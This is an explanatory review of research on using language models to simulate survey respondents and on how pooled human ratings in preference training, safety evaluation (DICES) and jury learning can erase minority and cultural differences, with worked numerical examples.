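The study covers 11 GPT and Claude models and 20 groups. It qualifies Ratto's results, because the best current models slightly beat the overall average. For broad groups such as men and women, whose views are close to the average, the overall result was as informative as 179 respondents, while the best model without survey data was only as informative as 34. When the prompt included the overall result, all 11 models beat it on average across the groups. But obtaining that result requires a real survey, so the method can supplement a poll but not replace it. It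 is also least useful in countries or communities that nobody has surveyed, where a simulated answer would be most tempting.

Ratto also found that, across all questions, the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a report from the Pew Research Center, tested digital twins and found especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults, so the affected groups aren't all disadvantaged ones. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), all three models tested were less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats on a question about vaccine safety. They also avoided the neutral option, which 26% of the human respondents had chosen. Many people choose a neutral option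 because they have no opinion, and a model that always infers a position from someone's profile leaves those people out.

### Groups that look too different or too alike

Researchers disagree about whether models exaggerate or understate the differences between groups. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), another part of the Pew report, Chapekis and colleagues found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups and make some answers look almost universal. *Necessary for What?* found that models make groups look more alike than they are. Ratto found both, depending on the topic.

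Both results could arise if models favour each group's most common answer. Suppose a model always gives that answer, and 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy. The model would answer yes for everyone in the first group and no for everyone in the second, so a gap of 20 points would become 100. If support were 70% and 55%, it would answer yes for everyone, and the gap of 15 points would become zero. In both cases, the disagreement within each group disappears. Models are rarely this extreme, but any tendency towards the most common answer would push the results in these directions.

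The amount of information in the prompt also matters. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had Claude and Llama models imitate American voters and compared the gaps between groups' votes with the real gaps. When the prompt contained a single attribute, such as gender, both models exaggerated the gaps several times over. A full profile reduced the exaggeration, but the gender and education gaps were still too wide. Removing education from Claude's prompt cut its largest error for an education group by 64%. Removing race did not help in the same way, because the rest of the profile didn't capture how votes differ between racial groups. A developer can't know which details will help without real votes to check against.

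There is also no reliable rule for which questions are safe to ask. *Necessary for What?* found that models preserved differences in people's circumstances but flattened or even reversed differences in attitudes, most of all between religious and ethnic groups. Ratto found that on some questions models erased differences in lived experience, such as access to services, while exaggerating other differences by education, sex and race. The two studies used different prompts, and *Necessary for What?* gave models individual people's records, which may explain the conflict. If models are weakest on attitudes, as *Necessary for What?* suggests, they are weak on social judgements in particular.

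Demographic prompts are a doubtful shortcut for content moderation. A platform that lacks Black or older raters might ask a model to judge posts as members of those groups would. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this approach with 23 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) on three tasks where people disagree. They compared the spread of the models' answers with that of real raters, using prompts with no demographic profile, one attribute, or several. Adding demographic details moved the models' answers closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, so leaving the details out would have represented minorities better. The effect was strongest for judgements of offensiveness, and combining attributes made it worse.

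### Outsiders' descriptions and lost variety

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) distinguishes two faults in how models represent groups. A model misportrays a group when its answers are closer to outsiders' imitations of the members than to the members' own answers. It flattens a group when its answers vary less than the members' do. A model can flatten a group without misportraying it. For example, it might reproduce one Muslim woman's opinions accurately but repeat them for every Muslim woman.

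Wang and colleagues trace misportrayal to the text that models learn from. Most writing doesn't state who wrote it. A blind person's restaurant review looks like any other, so a model has no reason to connect it with blindness. Text that does contain the word "blind" is at least as likely to come from a sighted person writing about blind people. A prompt that asks for a blind person's view therefore leads the model to draw on what sighted people write. With dialect and hate speech, raters who didn't know a speaker's background judged the words by their own standards, whereas here the model is given the background and answers with what others associate with it.

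Pictures can trigger similar associations. Howard, Su and Fraser (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, showed models images of the same person in different religious, national and economic settings and asked what values the person held. One model, Qwen2.5-VL, named more values related to care when the person was in a church, and relatively more related to loyalty and sanctity when the person was in a Hindu temple or Shinto shrine. The researchers also compared such answers with two international surveys, and several models reversed the relationship that one of them, the World Values Survey, shows between people's economic position and their respect for authority. Two other models hardly varied their answers between religious settings, even though they could often recognise the setting. The main tests used six open-weight models, most of them small.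 A seventh, Gemma 4, declined to attribute values to the person more than 90% of the time, which avoids the stereotype.

The explanation for flattening is less convincing. Wang and colleagues attribute it to cross-entropy, the quantity that training minimises, which they argue rewards a model for the likelier output and discourages variety. But cross-entropy doesn't reward certainty where people differ. If 70% of a group says yes, and the model gives "yes" a probability of q, the average loss is

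−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

This is lowest, at 0.61, when q is 0.7, and more than doubles to 1.39 when q is 0.99. A model that learned perfectly from the group's own answers would therefore keep the 30%. That variety can still be lost later, when a user takes only the most likely answer or when the developer trains the model further on people's preferences between replies.

Flattening matters even if the average is right. Wang and colleagues point out that marginalised groups have long been portrayed one-dimensionally, and that someone who treats a group as uniform can't notice the people who belong to two groups at once. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* found such errors, which varied across combinations of characteristics and would be missed by testing one characteristic at a time.

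A simulation can match how common each answer is in a population without matching which answers tend to come from the same people. For example, in a country where half the population is religious and half opposes divorce, these may be mostly the same people. A simulation could get both proportions right but have religious and secular people oppose divorce equally often. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tested for this with the World Values Survey. A model with extra training on demographic data came closer to the spread of answers to each question, while a model with persona prompts did slightly better on how answers to different questions are related. Neither reproduced the human pattern of correlations. Cultural consensus theory identifies groups from such patterns, so simulated respondents are a poor way to find out how many answer keys a country has.

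### A panel of four personas

Several personas might represent a country better than one. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, May 2026) introduced DISCA, a method that works like a small survey panel. Three of its four personas represent young, middle-aged and older people in a country, and the fourth represents the country as a whole. Each persona is a prompt in the local language that draws on the World Values Survey.

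The main test uses crash dilemmas, in which a car must hit one of two groups of people. For each persona, the method subtracts the model's score for option A from its score for option B. A gap of +2 is a strong preference for B, and −2 is a strong preference for A. The average gap across the four personas gives the main correction to the model's default answer.

Dao-Sy and colleagues argue that the model should move less when the personas disagree. If Δ is the true distance between the model's default and the country's preference, τ² is the variance between personas, and N is the number of personas, the best fraction of the correction to apply is

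γ = Δ² / (Δ² + τ² / N)

With four personas and Δ = 1, this is 80% if τ is 1 and 50% if τ is 2. Nobody knows Δ beforehand, so the formula guides the design but can't set the correction directly. The method instead searches near the average for a compromise that no persona strongly objects to. If three personas have gaps of +1 and the fourth has −2, the average is +0.25, which favours an option that one age group firmly rejects. The search counts a loss for one persona more heavily than an equal gain for another. The method runs the search twice and keeps less of the result if the two runs differ. Finally, it pulls the answer towards the decisions it has already made for the same country.

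Across 20 countries, DISCA brought all seven open-weight models closer to people's measured preferences, reducing the error by 10% to 24% for six of them and by 3% for the smallest. Giving a model a paragraph describing the country's values barely changed its answers. DISCA's gains are useful for countries that have survey data but can't afford to train their own model. But when Dao-Sy and colleagues switched off the method's parts one at a time, they found that averaging the personas and pulling towards earlier decisions accounted for most of the improvement. The treatment of disagreement, which gives the method its name, contributed much less.

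One reason may be that the personas disagreed on only about one scenario in ten. Four people drawn at random would all agree on about nine scenarios in ten only if about 97% of the population agreed on each one. If 70% agreed, all four would give the same answer about 25% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair because each persona represents a whole age group, and the majorities of several age groups can agree while many individuals dissent. But this also means that the panel carries little information about those dissenters. Its personas also don't differ by religion, ethnicity or region.

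Agreement between the personas isn't good evidence that they are right. The formula assumes that their errors are independent, which Dao-Sy and colleagues call a simplification because the same model plays all four. If the model has a mistaken idea of Vietnam, the young and old Vietnamese personas are likely to share it. The benchmark scores the model against one set of average preferences per country, so it can't penalise a loss of minority views.

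### Answers that depend on the wording

All these results come from asking models survey questions, and critics doubt that the answers mean much. Pothugunta and Lalor cite *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), in which Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell showed that the results of such tests can change with the prompt or its framing. If a model's answers match those of Germans under one wording and those of Malaysians under another, it makes little sense to say that the model has German values.

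Pothugunta and Lalor checked this by analysing their six prompts separately. The wording made a measurable difference, but the domain and the type of country mattered more. This is only a partial answer, because the prompts differed mainly in the instructions for replying and all asked the same survey questions. The prompts also produced less stable results for the less diverse countries, which had the largest gap in the study.

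Chance variation between runs seems to be a smaller problem. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, and simulated 500 repetitions in which each profile went to the model once. On average, all 24 main comparisons of how well the spread of answers matched kept their direction. Deliberate changes to the prompt did matter, and a change that improved one measure could worsen another. For example, if 70% of people say yes and nothing in their profiles reveals who, a model that answers yes for everyone matches 70% of individuals but gets the spread wrong. A model that says yes at random 70% of the time gets the spread right but matches only 58% of individuals (0.7² + 0.3²). Researchers who choose prompts by how many individuals they match will therefore tend to choose ones that leave out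 the minority's answer.

Simulated survey answers can be repeatable and still be wrong. Jahn, Klinke and colleagues surveyed people about plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves and generated 21 matching datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on the blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), reports that the simulated samples became surprisingly good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not equally good at reproducing the human ones. A food company that repeated its simulated test would gain confidence in the results without learning more about what customers think.

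The objection is a strong reason not to describe a model as having the values of a particular nation. It doesn't weaken the case against using models as substitutes for people, because a model whose opinions change with the phrasing is a worse substitute. The good results also depend on the prompt. Adding one number to the prompt took Claude Fable 5.2 from being worth 27 respondents to being worth 163, so a firm that advertises the accuracy of its simulated public needs to have measured it with the prompt it sells. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review of the methods, recommends checking against outside data from the intended population, with separate checks for small groups and for use across cultures.

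## Training chat assistants on pooled ratings

Many developers of chat assistants pay raters to judge the assistant's answers. To assess safety, raters read a conversation and decide whether the assistant's last reply is harmful or offensive, much as other raters label posts for hate speech. To record preferences, they read two or more answers to the same question and choose the best. Developers usually pool these judgements, so users everywhere get an assistant trained to meet one combined standard.

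### From choices to a score

Raters can compare only a tiny fraction of the answers an assistant might give, so developers use the raters' choices to train a reward model, which can score any answer. They then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse what the scores mean when raters want different things. The standard method assumes that each answer, a, has a score, u(a), and that the chance of a rater choosing a over b is

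exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

where exp(x) means e to the power of x. This is the Bradley-Terry formula. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of three points to 95%. Training works backwards from the choices to the scores that make them most likely. If 60% of raters choose A over B, the best-fitting lead is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41.

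One response's lead over another in pooled ratings doesn't show whether all raters find the choice hard or two groups hold firm and opposite views. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger of pooling ratings with an imaginary assistant for students applying to college. Suppose that 80% of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The reward model would learn to score answers about the grant lower, and the assistant would mention it less. Richer students would save a few seconds of reading, while poorer ones might not find out how they could afford college. When raters choose between two answers, they show which one they prefer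 but not how much is at stake. The researchers prove that no method can always work out from such choices which answer has the greatest average benefit, even with unlimited data.

### How the majority's second choice can win

With only two answers to compare, the reward model sides with the majority. With three, it may not. Suppose that 60% of people rank A over B over C, and the other 40% rank B over C over A. Each row of the table gives the share of people who choose that answer over each of the others:

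| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| **B** | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| **C** | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Most people rank A first, but the reward model scores B highest. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare every pair equally often, the model's scores rank the options in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that, with three options, gives two points to each person's first choice and one to the second.

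The best-fitting scores are 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. With these scores, the formula predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, but only 40% do. Collecting more choices wouldn't correct the error, because no set of three scores fits all three results.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) counts this among the known failures of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head. Whether it is a failure here is debatable, because B is everyone's first or second choice and could be a fairer compromise than A, which 40% rank last. But B wins only because raters also compare C, which nobody ranks first. If they compare only A and B, A wins. Pooled preference training is therefore not simply majority rule, and its result depends on which answers raters compare.

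It also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60% pretended to like C better than B, B's total would fall to 0.8 and A would come first.

Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. When a model was trained on only one kind of choice, the answers explained 89% or 77% of the variation in scores, depending on the kind. When a model was trained on both, they explained 53%, although the model wasn't told which instruction each rater had followed. A wide range can therefore be a sign to developers that raters are applying different standards. It doesn't identify the raters, and this test mixed two instructions, not two cultures.

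### Which answers raters can choose from

Raters usually compare answers that an AI model has written, so the range of those answers limits the preferences they can express. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the replies are secular, raters who wanted a religious one can't show this through their choices.

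The researchers, most of whom work at Meta, first measured how much people differ. YouGov, a polling company, recruited about 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose the best of four answers. For most requests, three of the answers represented the two ends and the middle of one of two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. The fourth answer was an ordinary one from Llama 3.3, a Meta model.

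Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged the scores for each person. In all five countries, people's averages clustered around the middle, but many fell clearly to one side. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same requests freely, and GPT-4o classified the answers. In English, nearly all the models' averages were on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41% of people matched or exceeded the lowest model scores on both dimensions.

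Part of this contrast comes from the method. If the requests were evenly divided between the two dimensions, each person's average rests on about seven choices. Someone who chose at random would then typically land about 0.15 from the middle, so some of the spread among people is due to chance. The models' averages are steadier because they cover all the requests. This makes the models look more uniform relative to people than they are, but it can't explain why they all lean the same way. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

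Making a model's output more random didn't reliably widen the range of answers. When Zhang and colleagues drew four separate answers from a model, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time. When they had the model write all four together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values," the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because one answer of a given kind makes another of the same kind less likely.

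They also tested whether a wider choice of answers helps models learn people's values. An AI judge picked the answers that best fitted a particular value, such as tradition, and the team trained Llama models on its choices. Models trained on choices among ordinary answers expressed the value hardly more than before. When the answers were varied, the trained models beat the original model in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. Varied answers from one model also worked better than ordinary answers from 21 models. This is good evidence that the available answers limit what training can achieve, but it doesn't show that people would like the trained models better, because the same AI judge chose the answers and graded the results.

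The team used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. The comparisons came from 3,603 paid raters in the five countries, not from the 15,000 people in the survey. HH-RLHF has 169,352 comparisons from only 115 raters, with one rater per request, so it can't be used to measure how much people disagree about the same answers. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 requests. That is enough to detect disagreement but not to establish a country's view, since ten raters split evenly across five countries would be only two per country.

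### How the combining rule changes a safety verdict

Safety ratings have the same shortage of raters. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, addressed it by collecting far more ratings per conversation than usual and keeping each rater's demographic details. They used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In one part, 173 raters in India and the United States judged 990 conversations, each of which received 60 to 70 ratings. In the other, 123 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations. The team removed 19 of these raters for poor-quality work, leaving 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters.

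Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe a conversation in which the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. The "unsafe" share was 36% among White raters and 70% among Black raters. A developer could reach either verdict from these answers:

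| The conversation is unsafe if | Share who said "unsafe" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of all raters say so | 59% | Unsafe |
| At least two thirds of all raters say so | 59% | Not unsafe |
| More than half of White raters say so | 36% | Not unsafe |
| More than half of Black raters say so | 70% | Unsafe |
| More than half of any ethnic group say so | 70% among Black raters | Unsafe |

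With only three raters, the verdict would depend heavily on who they were. Going by the shares above, the chance that at least two of them would call this conversation unsafe is about 30% if all three are White and 78% if all three are Black.

This part of DICES combines each rater's answers into one verdict before any pooling across raters. Each rater answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" made that rater's overall verdict "unsafe". A rater who thought a reply took a political side therefore counted the same as one who thought it incited hatred.

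Safety experts who write rating guidelines and oversee safety evaluations also judged the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the raters' majority on 34% of them. The experts called 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority called them safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%. A company that relied on such experts instead of a broad group of raters would therefore apply a much stricter standard, at least to conversations like these.

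The racial gap in the lynching example is larger than in the data as a whole. Homan and colleagues analysed 252 raters across both parts of DICES and found no clear difference by race alone after accounting for gender, age and education. Race mattered more in combination with gender. They estimate that East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to give an answer other than "safe". A single "Asian" category, like the one in Aroyo and colleagues' summary, would hide these opposite patterns.

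These estimates are uncertain because the data include only 24 East Asian raters, men and women combined. Demographics and the round of data collection together explained 28% of the variation in ratings, and including combinations of race with other characteristics raised this only to 30%. The 28% overstates the role of demographics, because the largest differences were between rounds, which varied in both raters and conversations.

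### Safety rules inferred from ratings

DICES records that groups disagree but not why. Asking raters to explain every answer is expensive, and people often can't report accurately how they made a decision. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* instead infers raters' unstated rules from their labels. The researchers listed features a conversation might have, such as a false claim presented as true or a chatbot that changes the subject. They used a language model to mark which features appeared in each of the 350 conversations, then fitted a set of rules to each rater's labels. Each rule is a combination of features, and a conversation counts as unsafe for that rater if it matches any of their rules.

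The first test of the approach used two artificial raters with known policies. GPT-4o labelled the same texts twice, once when told to treat weapons as safe and once when told to treat drugs as safe. Comparing the inferred policies correctly identified the difference. The features specific to the policy that treated weapons as safe all concerned drugs, and those specific to the other policy all concerned weapons.

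In DICES, the method helped separate mistakes from differences of opinion. Some raters called a conversation unsafe because the user was offensive, even when the chatbot replied safely. They had misunderstood the task, which was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The instructions were unclear about whether changing the subject was enough, so this was a reasonable reading of them.

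The researchers then inferred rules for whole groups from the majority answer within each group, and compared them with the rules for the overall majority vote. Most groups had rules that identified conversations the group called unsafe but the overall majority called safe.

Groups of raters also disagreed about particular conversations. In one, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the chatbot responded kindly before changing the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials considered the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot recommended tea for a cough. College-educated raters called this advice unsafe, but those with a high-school education or less did not.

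Such examples are useful leads but weak evidence about generations or social classes. Each comes from a single conversation, and many rules could fit a group's answers to only 350 conversations. The researchers also count 123 raters, so they appear to include the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues removed. Taking the majority answer within each group hides any minority view within it.

The researchers suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority, so that the combined policy covers harms that any group recognises. This would help in cases like the lynching conversation, if Black raters were outnumbered. But these rules can only make a conversation count as more unsafe, so each added group would make the assistant more restrictive for everyone. They can't represent a group that finds the majority too strict, such as speakers of African American English whose harmless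 posts outsiders mistake for insults.

### Three ways to reflect different values

A developer could also stop looking for one verdict and design the assistant to reflect people's disagreement. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three forms of this idea, pluralistic alignment. Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to move an elderly parent into a care home:

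| Form | The assistant's response | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out all the reasonable answers | Somebody must decide which answers are reasonable |
| Steerable | Answers from a perspective that the user or developer chooses, such as a religion | The answer may be a stereotype |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do | Harmful opinions appear as often as people hold them |

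The Overton form, named after the political term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable, suits requests for advice. The steerable form suits assistants that people want to customise, and the distributional form suits simulated surveys.

Training an assistant to maximise a reward works against the distributional form. If 60% of people prefer A to B, A has the higher score, so the assistant gets the highest reward by giving A every time. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to international survey questions with people's answers, before and after developers trained the models as assistants. They measured the difference using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same proportions. For comparison, the answers of Americans and Japanese people were 0.26 apart. Training increased the distance from Americans' answers from 0.37 to 0.53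 for a version of Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3. These models are now old, and the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward model because their training included more than preference ratings.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 papers available by October 2026. Of these, 29 specified both a form of pluralism and a real population to compare the model with. Some covered several combinations of the two, so the counts by form add up to more than 29: 18 distributional, 16 steerable and 4 Overton. All four Overton cases treated the population as a whole, and none tested whether an assistant covers the range of views within a particular country or minority group.

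Wu and Bodhwani also explain how a model can match a population perfectly and still misrepresent every group in it. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other choose answer A. A model that reverses these figures still predicts the correct overall result, 50%, but is wrong by 60 points about each group. A small error can also eliminate a minority answer. If 70%, 20% and 10% of people choose three different answers and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%, it misplaces only 10 points but leaves out an answer that one person in ten gave.

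For the Overton form, they recommend measuring coverage and validity. Coverage is the share of people's views that the assistant mentions, and validity is the share of the views it mentions that people really hold. If people hold four views and the assistant lists six, including three of those four, its coverage is 75% and its validity is 50%. Without the validity measure, a developer could raise an assistant's score by having it invent opinions.

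An answer that avoids taking sides doesn't necessarily cover more views. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a finding that more politically neutral models tended to cover fewer viewpoints, though the correlation was moderate. Developers could train for coverage directly. One earlier system combined several models, each representing a community, and needed another model to summarise their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to train a single small model to give several viewpoints.

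Naming a group in a prompt can produce a stereotype, so tests of the steerable form must check whether the prompt improves the answer or merely changes it. Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring how far the model's answers are from the group's real ones, with and without the prompt. The prompt has worked only if it reduces the distance. Tests may also need to examine how a model reaches its answers, because one that reaches the right verdicts for the wrong reasons could fail on a new kind of case. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models decide cases in line with the policies of different organisations. In one domain, models had similar accuracy, but their decision processes differed greatly in how well they matched the policy.

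### Which views to serve

Critics can object that an assistant should not reflect every view people hold. A distributional model would give racist answers as often as the population does, an Overton model could present a fringe belief as a serious alternative, and a steerable model could produce hate speech on request. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge these risks and want developers to offer many perspectives only "within an acceptable range", but they don't say whom an assistant should represent.

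The range is hard to set under their definitions, which count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population" agree with it. Developers may add other restrictions, for example for safety. A threshold of 10% support would exclude a racist belief held by 2% of a country, but also the mourning customs of a religion with 2% of the population. Both might pass in a region where they are more common, so the choice of population matters as much as the threshold. A developer who wants to keep the custom and exclude the racism has to judge the views themselves, which raises the same question of authority as a written rule on hate speech.

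Giving more weight to dissatisfied people doesn't avoid that judgement either. Sorensen and colleagues describe rules for combining ratings that range from maximising average satisfaction to maximising that of the least satisfied person. A rule that protects the least satisfied could preserve the information about Pell Grants, because leaving it out harms poorer students far more than including it bothers richer ones. Choosing the panel of raters is another way to give a group more influence.

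The same rule could also let bigots veto an answer that most people prefer. Suppose an answer that treats gay couples like any other couple gets 9 out of 10 from 95% of people and 0 from the rest, while an evasive answer gets 4 from everyone. The first answer has the higher average, 8.55 to 4, but the rule favours the evasive one because the least satisfied people give it 4 rather than 0. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

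The objection is much weaker when serving a view doesn't harm other people. A religious user who gets a religious reply about grief doesn't prevent anyone else from getting a secular one. The objection also concerns what an assistant should output, not which opinions researchers should record. Zhang and colleagues make this distinction about their own experiments. They trained models to express traditional, secular, survival and self-expression values to find out what models could learn from the data, but they don't advocate deploying a model optimised for only one of these. A developer who decides not to serve a view can still keep the ratings of the people who hold it, so that others can check whom the decision affects.

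## Jury learning and other models that keep each rater's judgement

Per-rater models predict each rater's own answer to a new item. This delays the step at which majority vote or averaging removes dissent, but somebody still has to turn the predictions into a decision. How they do this largely determines whether minority views have any effect.

### One encoder, many raters

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* that majority vote discards raters' consistency as well as their dissent. Suppose two posts contain the same insult but are rated by different groups. If most of the first group find it hateful and most of the second don't, the posts get opposite labels, even if every rater was consistent. A model trained on these labels has to learn contradictory answers to nearly the same question.

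Their per-rater model has two parts. An encoder, the language model BERT, turns post i into 768 numbers, hᵢ. Each rater j then has a separate set of weights, wⱼ, and a baseline, bⱼ, which give the probability that this person would call the post hateful:

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wⱼ · hᵢ + bⱼ)))

The expression in the inner brackets is the same kind of weighted sum that predicts average impressions of faces, except that each person has their own weights. Training compares each output only with answers that the rater gave. A post with three ratings therefore adjusts three raters' weights and the encoder, which is trained on everyone's answers.

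Davani and colleagues tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. At least three of the 18 raters judged each post. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged posts that were hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model found.

| Model | Score against majority labels | Score against individual raters | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 57.3 | – | 20.5 minutes |
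| A separate model for each rater | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 minutes |
| Shared encoder, one output per rater | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 minutes |

The separate models were worst at predicting the majority labels, probably because some raters had labelled too few posts to train a whole model. The shared encoder solved this problem and took almost no extra time. Nobody scored the first model against individual raters, so we can't tell from the table how much closer the per-rater model came to each person's views.

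Davani and colleagues feared that the method would require too much computation with thousands of raters. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues later used it for 5,002 raters in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023). Each rater adds only 1,538 parameters, so together they add about 7.7 million to an encoder that has 125 million.

### Reading out the answers

Suppose ten people, four of whom belong to the same church, rate three kinds of post:

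| Raters | Church members? | Jokes about a saint | Jokes about prayer | Swearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Yes | Offensive | Offensive | Offensive |
| D | Yes | Fine | Fine | Fine |
| E | No | Offensive | Offensive | Fine |
| F | No | Fine | Fine | Offensive |
| G, H, I, J | No | Fine | Fine | Fine |

A per-rater model that has learned these habits perfectly will correctly predict all ten judgements of a new joke about the saint, four of them "offensive". If the developer averages the predictions, the result is 40% and the joke passes as fine. The other six raters outvote A, B, C and E, as they would if the developer had trained the model on majority labels.

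Davani and colleagues' model took a majority vote of its 18 outputs. Everyone who rated the post "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" labelled it hate speech, but only 44% of the outputs did, so the model classified it as not hate speech. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may also have hidden minority predictions in their HateXplain test.

A developer could instead use the outputs to measure disagreement. Multiplying the share of outputs for "offensive" by the share against gives 0 when the outputs are unanimous and a maximum of 0.25 when they split evenly. The joke about the saint scores 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. In the Gab data, this measure averaged 0.049 when the model's final answer matched the majority label and 0.170 when it didn't, so a platform could use it to choose posts for human review. However, its correlation with raters' actual disagreement is only about 0.47.

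### Choosing the jurors

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the operator of a system decide whose predicted answers count. It uses a dataset in which 17,280 Americans rated the toxicity of 107,620 social media comments on a scale from 0 to 4. Five people rated each comment, and most people rated about 20 comments.

The jury learning model predicts how each rater would judge a comment, much as a film recommendation service predicts how each viewer would rate a film. It combines numbers that describe the comment, the rater, and the groups the rater belongs to, based on traits such as gender, race and political affiliation. The group information lets the model use ratings from similar people when someone has left few ratings. The rater's own numbers capture how that person differs from the group.

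The operator then specifies a jury, usually of 12 people, by reserving seats for groups or for particular raters. The program draws raters who fit the seats, predicts each one's rating and averages the predictions. It does this for 100 juries and reports the median result, which limits the influence of an unusual draw. A comment with an average of 1 or more counts as toxic. The jurors never see the comment or discuss it, as a real jury would.

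To see how a jury's make-up matters, suppose that in a large pool of people, 75% of church members and one in six of the others object to jokes about the saint, the same rates as among the ten raters. Objectors rate the joke 2 and everyone else rates it 0, so a jury needs six objectors to average 1.

| Seats for church members | Seats for others | Median jury's average | Juries that find the joke toxic | Verdict |
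|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0.67 | 19% | Not toxic |
| 8 | 4 | 1.17 | 80% | Toxic |

Each rater in the pool holds the same views in both rows. The program also shows the operator how results vary between juries, so the operator can see when, for example, one jury in five would reverse the verdict.

The program can also search for the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse a verdict. It uses each group's average prediction, which is 1.5 for church members and 0.33 for the others. Replacing three of the others on the first jury with church members would raise its expected average to (7 × 1.5 + 5 × 0.33) / 12, or 1.01, just enough for "toxic". Operators can also vary the jury by topic, for example by giving women half the seats when a post mentions #MeToo.

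Because the jurors' ratings are predicted, a close verdict is unreliable. Gordon and colleagues checked the model against 550 sets of ten real ratings. The predicted average differed from the real one by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for a standard classifier. An error of 0.27 could reverse the verdict of 1.17 in the table.

The researchers asked moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord and Reddit, to design juries for an imaginary platform. In the 16 responses they could analyse, non-White people were represented 2.9 times as heavily on the juries as among the dataset's raters, and non-binary people 31.5 times as heavily. On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions. Two randomly chosen raters disagreed 46.4% of the time on the comments whose classifications were reversed, compared with 37.2% on the rest.

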